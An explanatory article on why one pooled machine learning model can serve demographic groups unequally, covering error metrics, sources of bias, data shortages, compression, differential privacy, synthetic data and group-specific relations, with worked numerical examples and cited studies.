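# Unequal performance of single machine learning models across diverse populations

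## How one model can serve groups unequally

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that turns information about a case into a prediction. It might turn an X-ray into a diagnosis, a recording into text, or a credit history into a chance of default. Programmers collect past cases with known answers and have a computer adjust the function's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the predictions come close to the answers. The result is usually a pooled model, which has one set of parameters fitted to everyone's combined data and used for everyone.

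A pooled model can do well on average and badly for particular groups. Researchers have documented such gaps between the sexes, between speakers of different dialects and between rich and poor countries. General-purpose language models show them too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture.

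### Fitting a model by its average error

Fitting a model starts with a loss, a number for how bad one prediction is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The computer runs the model on the training examples, averages the losses, changes the parameters slightly in a direction that lowers the average, and repeats. Statisticians call the principle behind this empirical risk minimisation. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) defines it as choosing, from all the functions under consideration, the one with the smallest average loss over the *n* training examples. Every example has the same weight, 1/*n*, whoever it came from.

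The people those examples came from are the training population. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) calls the people the model is applied to after its release the use population. The two populations may differ. In the paper's example, data that represent Boston well may badly represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later.

### Measuring error group by group

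Group error is the model's average error among the members of one group. If a speech recogniser gets 6 of every 100 words wrong for Scottish speakers, its group error for them is 6%. Worst-group error is the highest group error among the groups being compared, so it depends on which groups the evaluators choose. If the group errors are 3% for Californians, 6% for Scots and 11% for Nigerians, the worst-group error is 11%.

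A yes-or-no prediction can be wrong in two ways: a false positive is a wrong "yes", such as a tuberculosis alarm for a healthy patient, and a false negative is a wrong "no", such as an all-clear for a patient who has tuberculosis. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, defines the false positive rate as the share of true "no" cases that receive a "yes", and the false negative rate as the share of true "yes" cases that receive a "no". Two groups with the same accuracy can differ in both rates. Ten mistakes per hundred people may be ten false alarms in one group and ten missed illnesses in another. These errors have different consequences. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in rapid COVID-19 screening in emergency departments, a high false negative rate leaves a group with too little monitoring, while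 a high false positive rate leads to needless tests.

Many models output a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that of 1,000 people given a 30% risk of an illness, 300 have it. A model can be calibrated for the whole population but not within each group. Suppose the 1,000 people are 500 men, of whom 100 are ill, and 500 women, of whom 200 are ill. The 30% estimate is right overall, but too high for the men, whose rate is 20%, and too low for the women, whose rate is 40%.

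### A million people and 38,000 errors

Suppose a model makes one prediction for each of a million people, with an error rate of 2% for the 900,000 people in group A and 20% for the 100,000 in group B. It makes 18,000 errors in group A and 20,000 in group B, or 38,000 in total. Its overall accuracy is therefore 96.2%, but more than half of its errors affect group B, which is a tenth of the population.

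The average conceals this because it is a sum of group errors weighted by group size:

overall error = (share of A × error in A) + (share of B × error in B)
= (0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 20%) = 1.8% + 2.0% = 3.8%

With more groups the sum has more terms, each with the group's share as its weight. One point of error in group A therefore counts as much as nine points in group B. Suppose that a developer can revise the model so that it does slightly better on A and much worse on B:

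| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, original model | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
| Number of errors | 18,000 | 20,000 | 38,000 |
| Error, revised model | 1% | 28% | 3.7% |
| Number of errors | 9,000 | 28,000 | 37,000 |

A fitting procedure that minimises average error selects the revised model over the original. The revised model also does better on a test that reports only overall accuracy, scoring 96.3% against 96.2%. A model's overall error can also change, even if the model doesn't, when it is used on a population that differs from the training population. If the original model is used where the two groups are equally large, its overall error rises to 11%.

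The weights on groups A and B in the average matter only when there is a trade-off between accuracy on one group and accuracy on the other. If the same parameters are best for both, minimising the average finds them and neither group is worse off. A trade-off arises when the groups differ in ways that are relevant to the prediction and the model cannot fit both equally well, or when it has too few examples of one group to learn from.

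The gap between average and worst-group accuracy varies across real datasets. Gourabathina and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way, by minimizing average error, on two sets of hospital records. On MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive care records, average accuracy was 80.0% and accuracy for the worst-served group was 72.1%. On GRACE, an international registry of patients with acute coronary disease, the figures were 95.1% and 93.3%.

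Group size does not account for every gap. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn et al., 2025) tested a model that predicts death in a US intensive care unit. It scored the model by the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model picks out a rare event. The model scored 0.61 overall and 0.45 for Black patients, who made up 9% of the data, but 0.56 for Asian patients and 0.77 for Hispanic patients, who made up only 2% and 3%. In significance tests, the model did better for White than for Black patients, but its differences between White and Hispanic patients and between White and Asian patients could be chance, given the small numbers. The measure also tends to fall when the event is rarer, and a smaller share of Black patients died (9%, against 13% overall), so part of the gap between Black and White patients may come from the measure itself. On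 another common measure, the area under the ROC curve, the model scored 0.86 for Black patients and 0.89 overall.

A group's share of the training data can also change over time. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) use "representation disparity" to mean low average error combined with high error for a small group. They note that people whom a product serves badly tend to stop using it, which removes their data from the next round of training. In one simulation, two groups of 1,000 users began with similar, high accuracy, and users left in proportion to the errors they encountered. Chance fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, the refitted model then favoured the larger one, and after 500 rounds the data contained almost nobody from the smaller group. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that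 this decline can begin when both groups have similar accuracy, but not how often it happens in practice.

### Unequal selection and inherited prejudice

People often confuse unequal accuracy with unequal selection, which means approving one group at a higher rate than another. A model that makes no mistakes can still select unequally. If 80 of every 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan and 60 of every 100 in another, a perfect predictor approves 80 and 60. To equalise the rates, the lender would have to refuse 20 people who would repay, lend to 20 who would not, or do some of each. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made this objection to demographic parity, the requirement that selection rates be equal. They added that equal rates can coexist with very unequal accuracy. For example, a firm may choose carefully among applicants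 from a group it knows well and almost at random among the rest, yet accept the same percentage of each.

Errors are also harder to compare when the outcome is more common in one group than in another. A test might detect 80% of the sick and wrongly flag 10% of the healthy in each of two groups of 1,000 people. If 500 people in the first group are sick, the test raises 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 89% of its alarms are correct. If 200 people in the second group are sick, it raises 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so only 67% are correct, even though the error rates are the same. *Classification* proves that when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a yes-or-no classifier that makes some false positives cannot have both equal error rates and equally trustworthy answers. The chapter also shows that the best possible probability score is calibrated within every group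 and will generally have unequal error rates. A gap in false positives can therefore arise even when the data is plentiful and the model is fitted well, so an auditor who finds one still has to look for its cause.

A separate problem arises when a model accurately reproduces past prejudice in its training data. Turkish pronouns do not mark gender, so a program that translates a Turkish sentence about a worker into English has to choose "he" or "she". In the textbook's *Introduction*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report that the proportions of men and women in the occupation, together with the habit of writing "he" when the gender is unknown, almost perfectly predict the choice. Because the program has learned the patterns in its text correctly, more text of the same kind would reinforce the stereotype.

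### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag sort the ways in which a machine learning system can do harm by the stage at which each one enters.

1. Historical bias arises when the data faithfully record a world whose patterns do harm. Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men because the texts behind them do.
2. Representation bias is a shortage of data from part of the use population, which makes the model less accurate there.
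3. Measurement bias enters when inputs or labels reflect the quantity of interest less faithfully for some groups than for others. Arrests are a poor stand-in for crime where police watch some neighbourhoods more closely.
4. Aggregation bias is the harm of fitting one relation between inputs and outcomes to groups for which that relation differs. An emoji or a hashtag may have a local meaning that a model of all social media posts misses.
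5. Learning bias comes from choices in training that widen existing gaps. Shrinking a model to save memory, for example, tends to preserve what it knows about common cases at the expense of rare ones.
6. Evaluation bias occurs when the data used to judge a model do not represent the use population.
7. Deployment bias is a mismatch between the purpose of a model and its use, as when a court uses a forecast of reoffending to decide the length of a sentence.

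Unequal performance comes mainly from representation, aggregation and measurement bias, each of which makes a pooled model wrong more often for some people than for others. Historical bias can exist even when a model is equally accurate for everyone. Learning bias mostly widens gaps that have another cause, and deployment bias arises after the model has made its prediction.

Different causes need different fixes, which Suresh and Guttag illustrate with two hypothetical colleagues. A medical researcher finds that a model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves it. Her co-worker has a model that scores job applicants' résumés, trained on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it rarely rates women as suitable. He adds many more women's résumés, with ratings from the same source, but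 the results don't change. More data helped the medical model because it had too few examples, but the hiring model was trained on faulty labels, and the added résumés had the same fault. If the problem had been aggregation, the fix would have been a model that could represent the difference between the groups.

### How a benchmark hides the gap

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test cases with agreed answers. If a benchmark contains few members of a group, errors caused by a shortage of training data on that group barely affect the score. Such a benchmark also hides aggregation bias, because a model that has learned only the majority's rule still gets nearly every test case right. Measurement bias is even harder to detect. When the benchmark's answers come from the same flawed source as the training labels, the model is marked correct for reproducing the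 flaw. Adding more people from the affected group does not help unless somebody measures the outcome more accurately.

Suresh and Guttag note that dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks. In the second, a system could fail on every image of a dark-skinned woman and still score 95.6%. Skin disease benchmarks had gaps in both coverage and label quality. Gao and colleagues report that the public ones contained no images of dark skin with cancer confirmed by biopsy, the most reliable form of diagnosis.

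The data used to evaluate language models can underrepresent many of the languages people use. Chatbot Arena, for example, produces an influential ranking from website visitors' comparisons of rival models' answers. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from a public Chatbot Arena dataset and found that 76.3% were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8% of the conversations, compared with 19.4% of internet users, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. Translation only partly solves this problem. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), an audit of 242 multilingual datasets, found that developers build most of them by translating English material, so a test in another language may contain nothing its speakers would ask about.

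Reporting results group by group is the obvious remedy, and without it an overall score says surprisingly little. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting*, give a formula for the worst result a group can have behind a given average, which follows from assigning every error to that group:

lowest possible group score = 1 − (1 − overall score) ÷ group's share

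For group B in the example of a million people, the result is 1 − 0.038 ÷ 0.1, or 62%. Walston and colleagues applied the formula to a commercial chest X-ray product that detected 84% of cases on average, in studies where women made up 47% of patients. Detection among women could have been as low as 66%. For a group with a 14% share, even an overall figure of 85% is compatible with detecting nothing. These are limits on what could be true, and nobody has shown that the product performs so badly for anyone. (Strictly, the share that matters is the group's share of the sick patients.)

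Published evidence seldom narrows those limits. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 validation studies of commercial AI products for radiology. Only 77 gave both the number of patients in each group and the results for each group, and newer studies were not significantly more likely to report results by group. Regulators' files also contain little of this information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found demographic characteristics for 4.5% of 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 1995 and 2023. Disclosure appears more common in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, which covers 168 devices from 2024. Of their summaries, 43.5% stated patients' sex and 15.5% their race or ethnicity, though a summary can state who took part without reporting how well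 the device worked for them. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product approved in Japan with performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity.

Breaking down test results by group afterwards is often not enough, because a test set large enough to measure overall performance may be too small to measure performance in each group. Walston and colleagues considered a tuberculosis detector with a target sensitivity near 90%, used in a population where one person in ten has the disease. They estimate that a reliable comparison of the sexes needs about 139 infected patients of each sex, or roughly 2,800 patients in total. By their calculation, 14 of 21 published tuberculosis datasets may be too small.

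## Too few examples of a group

Representation bias, a shortage of training data from some of the people a model is used on, is the most familiar explanation for unequal accuracy. Suresh and Guttag describe three causes. Developers may take their data from a different population, as with the Boston records used in Indianapolis. A group may also be small in the population itself. If 5% of adults aged 18 to 40 are pregnant, only 5% of a representative sample of them will be. The sampling may also be uneven, as when records of an infectious disease cover only the people whom doctors thought ill enough to screen. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, was sampled unevenly, with about 45% of its images coming from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

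The remedy depends on why the group has few examples. Ten times as many records, gathered in the same way, would include ten times as many pregnant patients, and the model would probably improve for them. But the extra records would not help people whom the collection method never reaches.

### How error falls as a group's data grows

A learning curve gives a model's error as a function of the number of training examples. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, use a separate curve for each group:

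group error ≈ δ + α × n^(−β)

Here *n* is the number of training examples from the group, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The second term is the extra error from too little data, with α setting its size and β setting how fast it shrinks as *n* grows. The formula describes a pattern that researchers have observed in many kinds of model, and it holds only once *n* is fairly large.

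Suppose δ is 5%, α is 2 and β is 0.5 for two groups, so each group's error is 5% + 2/√*n*. Group A has 10,000 examples and an error of 7%. Group B has 400 examples and an error of 15%, although its members are no harder to predict. Adding 1,200 examples of group B would cut its error to 10%, while adding the same number to group A would cut its error by only about a tenth of a point. If group B's floor were 9% instead of 5%, a gap of four points would remain even with unlimited data for both groups.

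This curve leaves out what a model can learn about one group from examples of another. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a term that shrinks as the total number of examples from any group grows. If the same rule holds for every group and the model can exploit that, the group's own count drops out of the formula and only the total matters.

### Noise, bias and variance

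A shortage of examples is only one possible source of a gap. To separate the sources, Chen and colleagues imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh random sample, and taking the majority vote of these models for each person. They then divide a group's error into three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available inputs would make.
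- Bias, in the statistician's sense, is the error that arises because the majority vote differs from that best prediction.
- Variance is the error that arises because individual models depart from the majority vote.

The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. (For yes-or-no predictions, some of the variance counts as negative, because when most models trained on different samples would be wrong about a person, a model that disagrees with them is right.) Having too few examples of a group mainly raises variance, because the result depends heavily on who happened to be in the sample, and adding more examples reduces it. A more flexible model can reduce a difference in bias, and better information about each person can reduce a difference in noise.

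Chen and colleagues tested the idea on US census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000. When they enlarged the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates shrank by 40%. Extrapolating this trend, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. On a second task, predicting ratings from the text of book reviews, they estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might close the gap completely.

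Their third task, using the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients to predict deaths, fits the shortage explanation less well. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%.

### Dividing a data budget

When developers can afford a fixed number of examples, they have to decide how many to take from each group. It may seem that a sample in proportion to the population would give the lowest overall error. Rolf and colleagues show that it generally does not. If β is the same for every group, the best share for a group is proportional to

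(population share × α)^(1/(β + 1))

In the numerical example above, let group B be 10% of the population and the budget 10,000 examples. The formula then gives group B about 19% of the budget:

| Examples from A and B | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 and 1,000 | 7.1% | 11.3% | 7.53% |
| 8,100 and 1,900 | 7.2% | 9.6% | 7.46% |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7.83% |

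This happens because each additional example from a group tends to reduce error less than the one before. The 9,000th example from group A helps so little that replacing it with one from group B lowers the average error across both groups. An equal split gives the lowest worst-group error, but it includes too many group B examples to minimize the average.

In experiments on five datasets, Rolf and colleagues found that the mix of groups in the training data could often vary widely with little effect on overall error, while the error for each group changed considerably. In those cases, a developer can reduce one group's error without raising the overall error much. Giving extra weight to the rare group's existing examples helped less than collecting data with a better mix of groups.

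The formula is hard to use because its constants have to be estimated. Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to choose the mixture for a new set of 40,000, and repeated this ten times with different pilot samples. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

### Removing a group from the training data

If a shortage of examples caused most gaps, removing more examples should widen them. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this on five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. They removed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training data and left the test data unchanged. They compared true positive rates, the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds. The table gives the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's, in percentage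 points, averaged over ten runs. The tabular results are for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs.

| Prediction, and group removed | 0% | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 8 | 9 | 9 | 21 |
| Income, unmarried people | 36 | 36 | 37 | 29 |
| Reoffending, African-American defendants | 17 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Local crime rate, non-white communities | 33 | 36 | 30 | 28 |
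| Employment, non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Credit risk, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Skin photographs, people with dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Most of the gaps barely changed, even when the group was entirely absent. Only the income gap for women and the X-ray gap widened by a statistically significant amount. The first jumped when no women were left, while the second had already widened when a fifth of the women were removed. The income gap for unmarried people narrowed. It was the largest gap with the full data, but a shortage of unmarried people can hardly have caused it, because they made up 52% of that dataset. Wrong labels had a larger effect than missing examples. When the researchers relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners, the income gap for women rose to 21 points, as much as when they removed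 every woman.

These results are strong evidence against the belief that under-representation explains most gaps, at least for tabular data of this kind, but they do not show that a group's data is worthless. The census data is large, and removing 80% of the women still leaves well over a thousand, which may be enough that a logistic regression would gain little from more. Some of the measurements were also very noisy. The credit-risk gap had a standard deviation of 13 points between runs with the full data, so a change of several points could easily go unnoticed.

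Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as a "blanket justification to neglect inclusion efforts". They suggest that when well-labelled data from a disadvantaged group is scarce, developers should use it first for testing, because testing without it would hide a problem.

### What this means for images and speech

Both image collections were medical, and none of the datasets contained speech. More evidence on images comes from *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned models (trained them further for a particular task) on datasets of a fixed size and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. The effect on that group's accuracy ranged from nothing to about 14 points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images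 from one source if the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

To explain the difference, Alloula and colleagues look at a network's internal representation, the list of numbers it converts an image into before its last layer makes the prediction. If sick people in two groups have similar representations, and healthy people do too, examples from one group can replace examples from the other. The researchers measure the distance between the groups' distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They prove that if this distance is at most ε, retraining the last layer on a different mixture of the groups changes a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

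In a toy experiment, a network that had already learned to sort coloured digits into odd and even coped with a colour missing from its fine-tuning data, because colour doesn't affect whether a digit is odd or even. It did much worse when the high digits or the low digits were missing instead. In the real datasets, models also tended to be more sensitive to a group's share of the data when the groups were further apart.

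Demographic groups were generally closer together than groups defined by how the image was made. In two large radiology models, balancing the fine-tuning data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by the type of procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised group accuracy by about three points. These results agree fairly well with the removal experiments. But Alloula and colleagues used only two-way groupings, such as white and non-white, and a coarse grouping can hide a smaller group that needs its own data.

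Speech is probably different, because an accent changes the sounds that a recogniser receives, and another language changes almost everything. On this theory, a group's own recordings should matter a great deal, but neither team tested this prediction.

In written language, *ATLAS* (2025) measured how much training on one language helps with another, for all pairings of 38 languages. Some data transfers between languages, but adding languages to a model of limited size can make it worse at each of them. For Hindi and Swahili, which have less text available, training repeatedly on the same text brought diminishing returns.

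### When more data does harm

Collecting more data can also reduce accuracy for the group a model serves worst. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect disease in one hospital's chest X-rays, then trained them again with a second hospital's images added. They tested both versions on four groups, the sick and healthy patients at each hospital. Accuracy for the worst group fell in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%, even though the new images came from one of the hospitals in the test. When the researchers cut the combined data to the size of the original set, so that only the mixture differed, it fell in 51% of comparisons.

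The likely cause is that the model bases its predictions partly on which hospital took the X-ray. X-rays contain traces of the hospital, and pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one of the collections and 1.3% in another, so this shortcut can lower the model's average error. It raises accuracy for sick patients where the disease is common and healthy patients where it is rare, and lowers it for everyone else. Accuracy rose and fell in this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases.

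These groups were not demographic, but a developer who collected all the new records for an under-represented group from a single clinic would run the same risk.

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) found similar uncertainty when predicting deaths in the intensive care units of 12 US hospitals. For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. But adding the similar hospitals' data also cut accuracy for the worst-served demographic group from 75% to 50%. At another hospital, the same strategy raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 58% to 83%. The test sets had only 400 patients each, so much of this difference may be due to chance.

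### Compression and private training

Compression, a common engineering step that makes a model small enough for a phone or a cheap server, can also reduce the model's performance more for rare groups than for others. Developers may prune the model, which means deleting most of its parameters, or quantize it, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned 95% of a network that recognised blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate rose, in relative terms, by 50% for men and by 6% for everyone else. They link the larger rise for men to the rarity of blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images. I would not draw a strong conclusion from that comparison alone.

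The false negative rate rose by 8% for men and 40% for everyone else, and the total error rate rose by about a quarter for both groups. The difference by age was more consistent, with the total error rate rising by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones.

*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) traces such differences to two properties of a group. The first is the size of its gradients, the changes to the parameters that would reduce the error on its examples. The second is how close its members lie to the boundary where the model's answer changes.

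When language models are compressed, the clearest losses are in languages other than English. When Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, stored models of under 4 billion parameters at 3 bits per parameter, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), English scores on a knowledge test fell by at most 5.4%, while one compressed model scored 3.6% in Hindi and Yoruba, below the 10% expected from guessing. Some languages with plenty of training text also suffered, so scarcity doesn't fully explain the losses. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) reports that the worse a language's translations were before compression, the more they deteriorated.

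However, the effect of compression depends on the method. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found that one common way of quantizing did not disproportionately reduce performance in languages other than English. For social groups rather than languages, *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) found that compression changed measures of stereotyping with no clear pattern.

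The other step is training with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. The usual method computes a gradient for each example, clips it to a maximum size and adds random noise. Rare groups tend to have larger gradients, so clipping removes more of what the model could learn from them, and the noise easily obscures what remains from their few examples.

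*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) found that private training reduced accuracy more on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones, and more on tweets in African-American English than on other tweets. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reported that private training lowered accuracy by 7 points on well-represented handwritten digits and by 68 points on a rare one. On another dataset in the same paper, accuracy fell more for men than for women, although it had been higher for men before.

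Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, also found that differential privacy harmed groups unequally on only some datasets and measures, and that tuning the training settings did not reliably remove the disparity. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical analysis, attributes the disparity to clipping, unequal amounts of data, and differences between groups in the strength of the useful signal.

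### Synthetic data in place of missing people

Developers can try to generate more data for a group that has too little, and results in medical imaging are encouraging. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that training first on synthetic chest X-rays improved accuracy for seven of eight groups defined by sex and race in one dataset, and for all eight in another. *FairGen* (2026), which generates skin photographs, brain scans and chest X-rays, narrowed gaps mainly by improving results for the group that was behind. In one comparison, the score for men rose from 0.71 to 0.74.

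*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tested how much real data this approach needs. The researchers added 40,000 synthetic scan slices, balanced across demographic groups, to real training sets of different sizes. They scored the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. With all 58,499 real slices, adding the synthetic ones raised the average score from 0.78 to 0.85 and the worst group's score from 0.17 to 0.33. Balancing the real data by discarding some of it raised the worst group's score only to 0.20 and lowered the average to 0.73. With only 500 real slices, adding the synthetic ones made the results worse, because the model couldn't learn enough from so few real slices to make up for the differences between synthetic and real images.

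Synthetic images thus worked best where real data was already plentiful, and even there the worst group's score stayed far below the average. A generator also has to learn what a group's scans look like from real scans of patients in that group, so it can produce variations on those patients but has no information about the features of other patients.

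## Groups that follow different rules or are measured differently

A pooled model can be wrong about a group even when it was trained on plenty of real data from that group. The same inputs may predict different outcomes in different groups, or the records may describe one group less accurately than another.

### One slope for two groups

A person in group *g* with inputs *x* has outcome *y* with probability p(y | x, g). A pooled model that is not given the group makes one prediction for each *x*, which can be right for everyone only if p(y | x, g) is the same in every group. Aggregation bias is the harm that results when this probability differs between groups. Statisticians call the underlying difference concept shift, which *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) defines as a difference between two populations in p(y | x) for at least some values of *x*.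 A difference in the inputs alone does not cause this harm. For example, one rule fits both older and younger people if older people have higher blood pressure but a given pressure brings the same risk at any age.

Suppose there is a single input *x*, with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. In group A the outcome rises by one unit for each unit of *x*, so the true slope is 1. In group B the outcome has nothing to do with *x*, so the true slope is 0. A developer fits one line, predicting *b* × *x* for everyone, by minimising the average squared error. The excess error, meaning the squared error beyond that of the best prediction for the group, is (1 − b)² in A and b² in B. If A's share of the data is *p*, the average excess error is

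p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b²

This is smallest when *b* equals *p*, which gives the following results:

| Training data and model | Slope | Excess error in A | Excess error in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% A, one slope | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% A, one slope | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Any mixture, one slope per group | 1 for A, 0 for B | 0 | 0 |

Balancing the data makes the groups' excess errors equal but does not remove them. The fitted slope of 0.5 is correct for neither group, and group A's excess error is now 25 times as large. If the population the model is used on is still 90% A, the average excess error rises from 0.09 to 0.25. A larger sample does not help either, because the best slope depends only on the groups' proportions in the data.

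To remove the error, a model must be able to tell the groups apart and use a different slope for each. Adding a fixed amount to the predictions for members of B does not help, because the best amount in this example is zero and the slope stays at 0.9. Training a separate model for each group avoids this problem. The problem occurs in genetic risk scores, because the link between a genetic marker and a disease can vary with ancestry.

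### What an emoji means in Chicago

Suresh and Guttag illustrate aggregation bias with tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, describe building a program to sort such tweets into aggression, loss and everything else, so that social workers and outreach workers could intervene before violence broke out. They collected the last 200 tweets of 279 users. They hired two young men, both former gang members, to interpret tweets, and used the interpretations to train social work students as labellers.

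The local meaning was often far from the obvious one. A clapping-hands emoji could refer to shooting someone. "Lacking" meant being caught off guard or, in some tweets, without a gun. One tweet that seemed to deny involvement in a killing was a line from a song by Lil Durk, a Chicago rapper. Another user, who seemed to be writing about marijuana, called it by the name of a rival whom the user had allegedly killed. A model fitted to Twitter as a whole learns the usual meanings of these words and symbols, which are wrong for these tweets.

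Frey and colleagues measured the difference on a simpler task, marking each word as a noun, verb and so on. A program they developed with the experts' interpretations was 89.8% accurate on tweets from the Chicago collection. A Carnegie Mellon University program made for Twitter in general was 81.5% accurate, so the local program made about 45% fewer errors. Aggregation bias may not explain the whole gap, because local spellings are also rare in general Twitter data and part of the gap may come from a shortage of examples.

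### When a flexible model can infer the group

A straight line has only one slope, but a large neural network can apply one rule to people who resemble group A and another to people who resemble group B. The network may not need group membership as an input, since it can infer the group from other inputs. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) counts a model as encoding group membership if the group can be recovered from the model's internal representation more often than by chance. However, a network may encode group membership without using it to apply different rules.

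Inferring group membership solves the problem only if the inputs indicate the group, the model is flexible enough to represent both rules, and the training data includes enough examples from the smaller group for the model to learn that group's rule.

A person's group is much easier to predict from the other inputs in some datasets than in others. Ceccon and colleagues trained classifiers to do this and scored them by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays and 0.93 for sex in census records, but only 0.68 for race in employment data.

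A fairly good clue to a person's group can still leave a large gap. In the earlier population that is 90% A, the model might get a clue that matches a person's group 90% of the time. When the clue indicates A, the person is almost certainly in A, and the best slope is 0.99. When it indicates B, the person is equally likely to be in either group, because A is nine times as large, and the best slope is 0.5. The clue reduces group B's excess error from 0.81 to 0.32 and raises group A's from 0.01 to 0.025, so B's is still about 13 times A's.

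A single model can perform poorly on a group even when its inputs identify that group almost perfectly. In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) discuss a study of chest X-rays by Larrazabal and colleagues. The networks were highly flexible and the images clearly revealed each patient's sex, so a network could in principle have learned the best rule for both sexes. But when one sex was scarce in the training data, the networks did worse on it than networks trained on that sex alone.

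Petersen and colleagues give several reasons why a single model may perform worse on a minority group that follows different rules. Minimising average loss gives most weight to the majority. Training also changes the parameters in small steps and usually favours simple rules, so it can settle on a rule that suits the majority before it finds a separate one for the minority. A more flexible model does not necessarily help, because the more separately it treats a small group, the less it learns about that group from everyone else, and the more its predictions depend on which of the group's members happened to be in the sample.

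### Labels and inputs that are less faithful for one group

Measurement bias means that records are less accurate for some groups, unlike the cases above, where the records were correct and only the relation between inputs and outcomes differed. Suresh and Guttag describe three ways this happens. A proxy may oversimplify what it represents, as when a college uses only grades to measure student success. The method of measurement may differ between groups, as when supervisors watch one factory more closely and so record more mistakes there. Or the same method may be less accurate for one group, as when doctors miss a condition more often in women.

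Suppose 40 of every 100 people in a group have a disease, but doctors diagnose only 30 of them. A model trained on the diagnoses will predict an average risk of 30%, and it will appear perfectly calibrated when tested against diagnoses.

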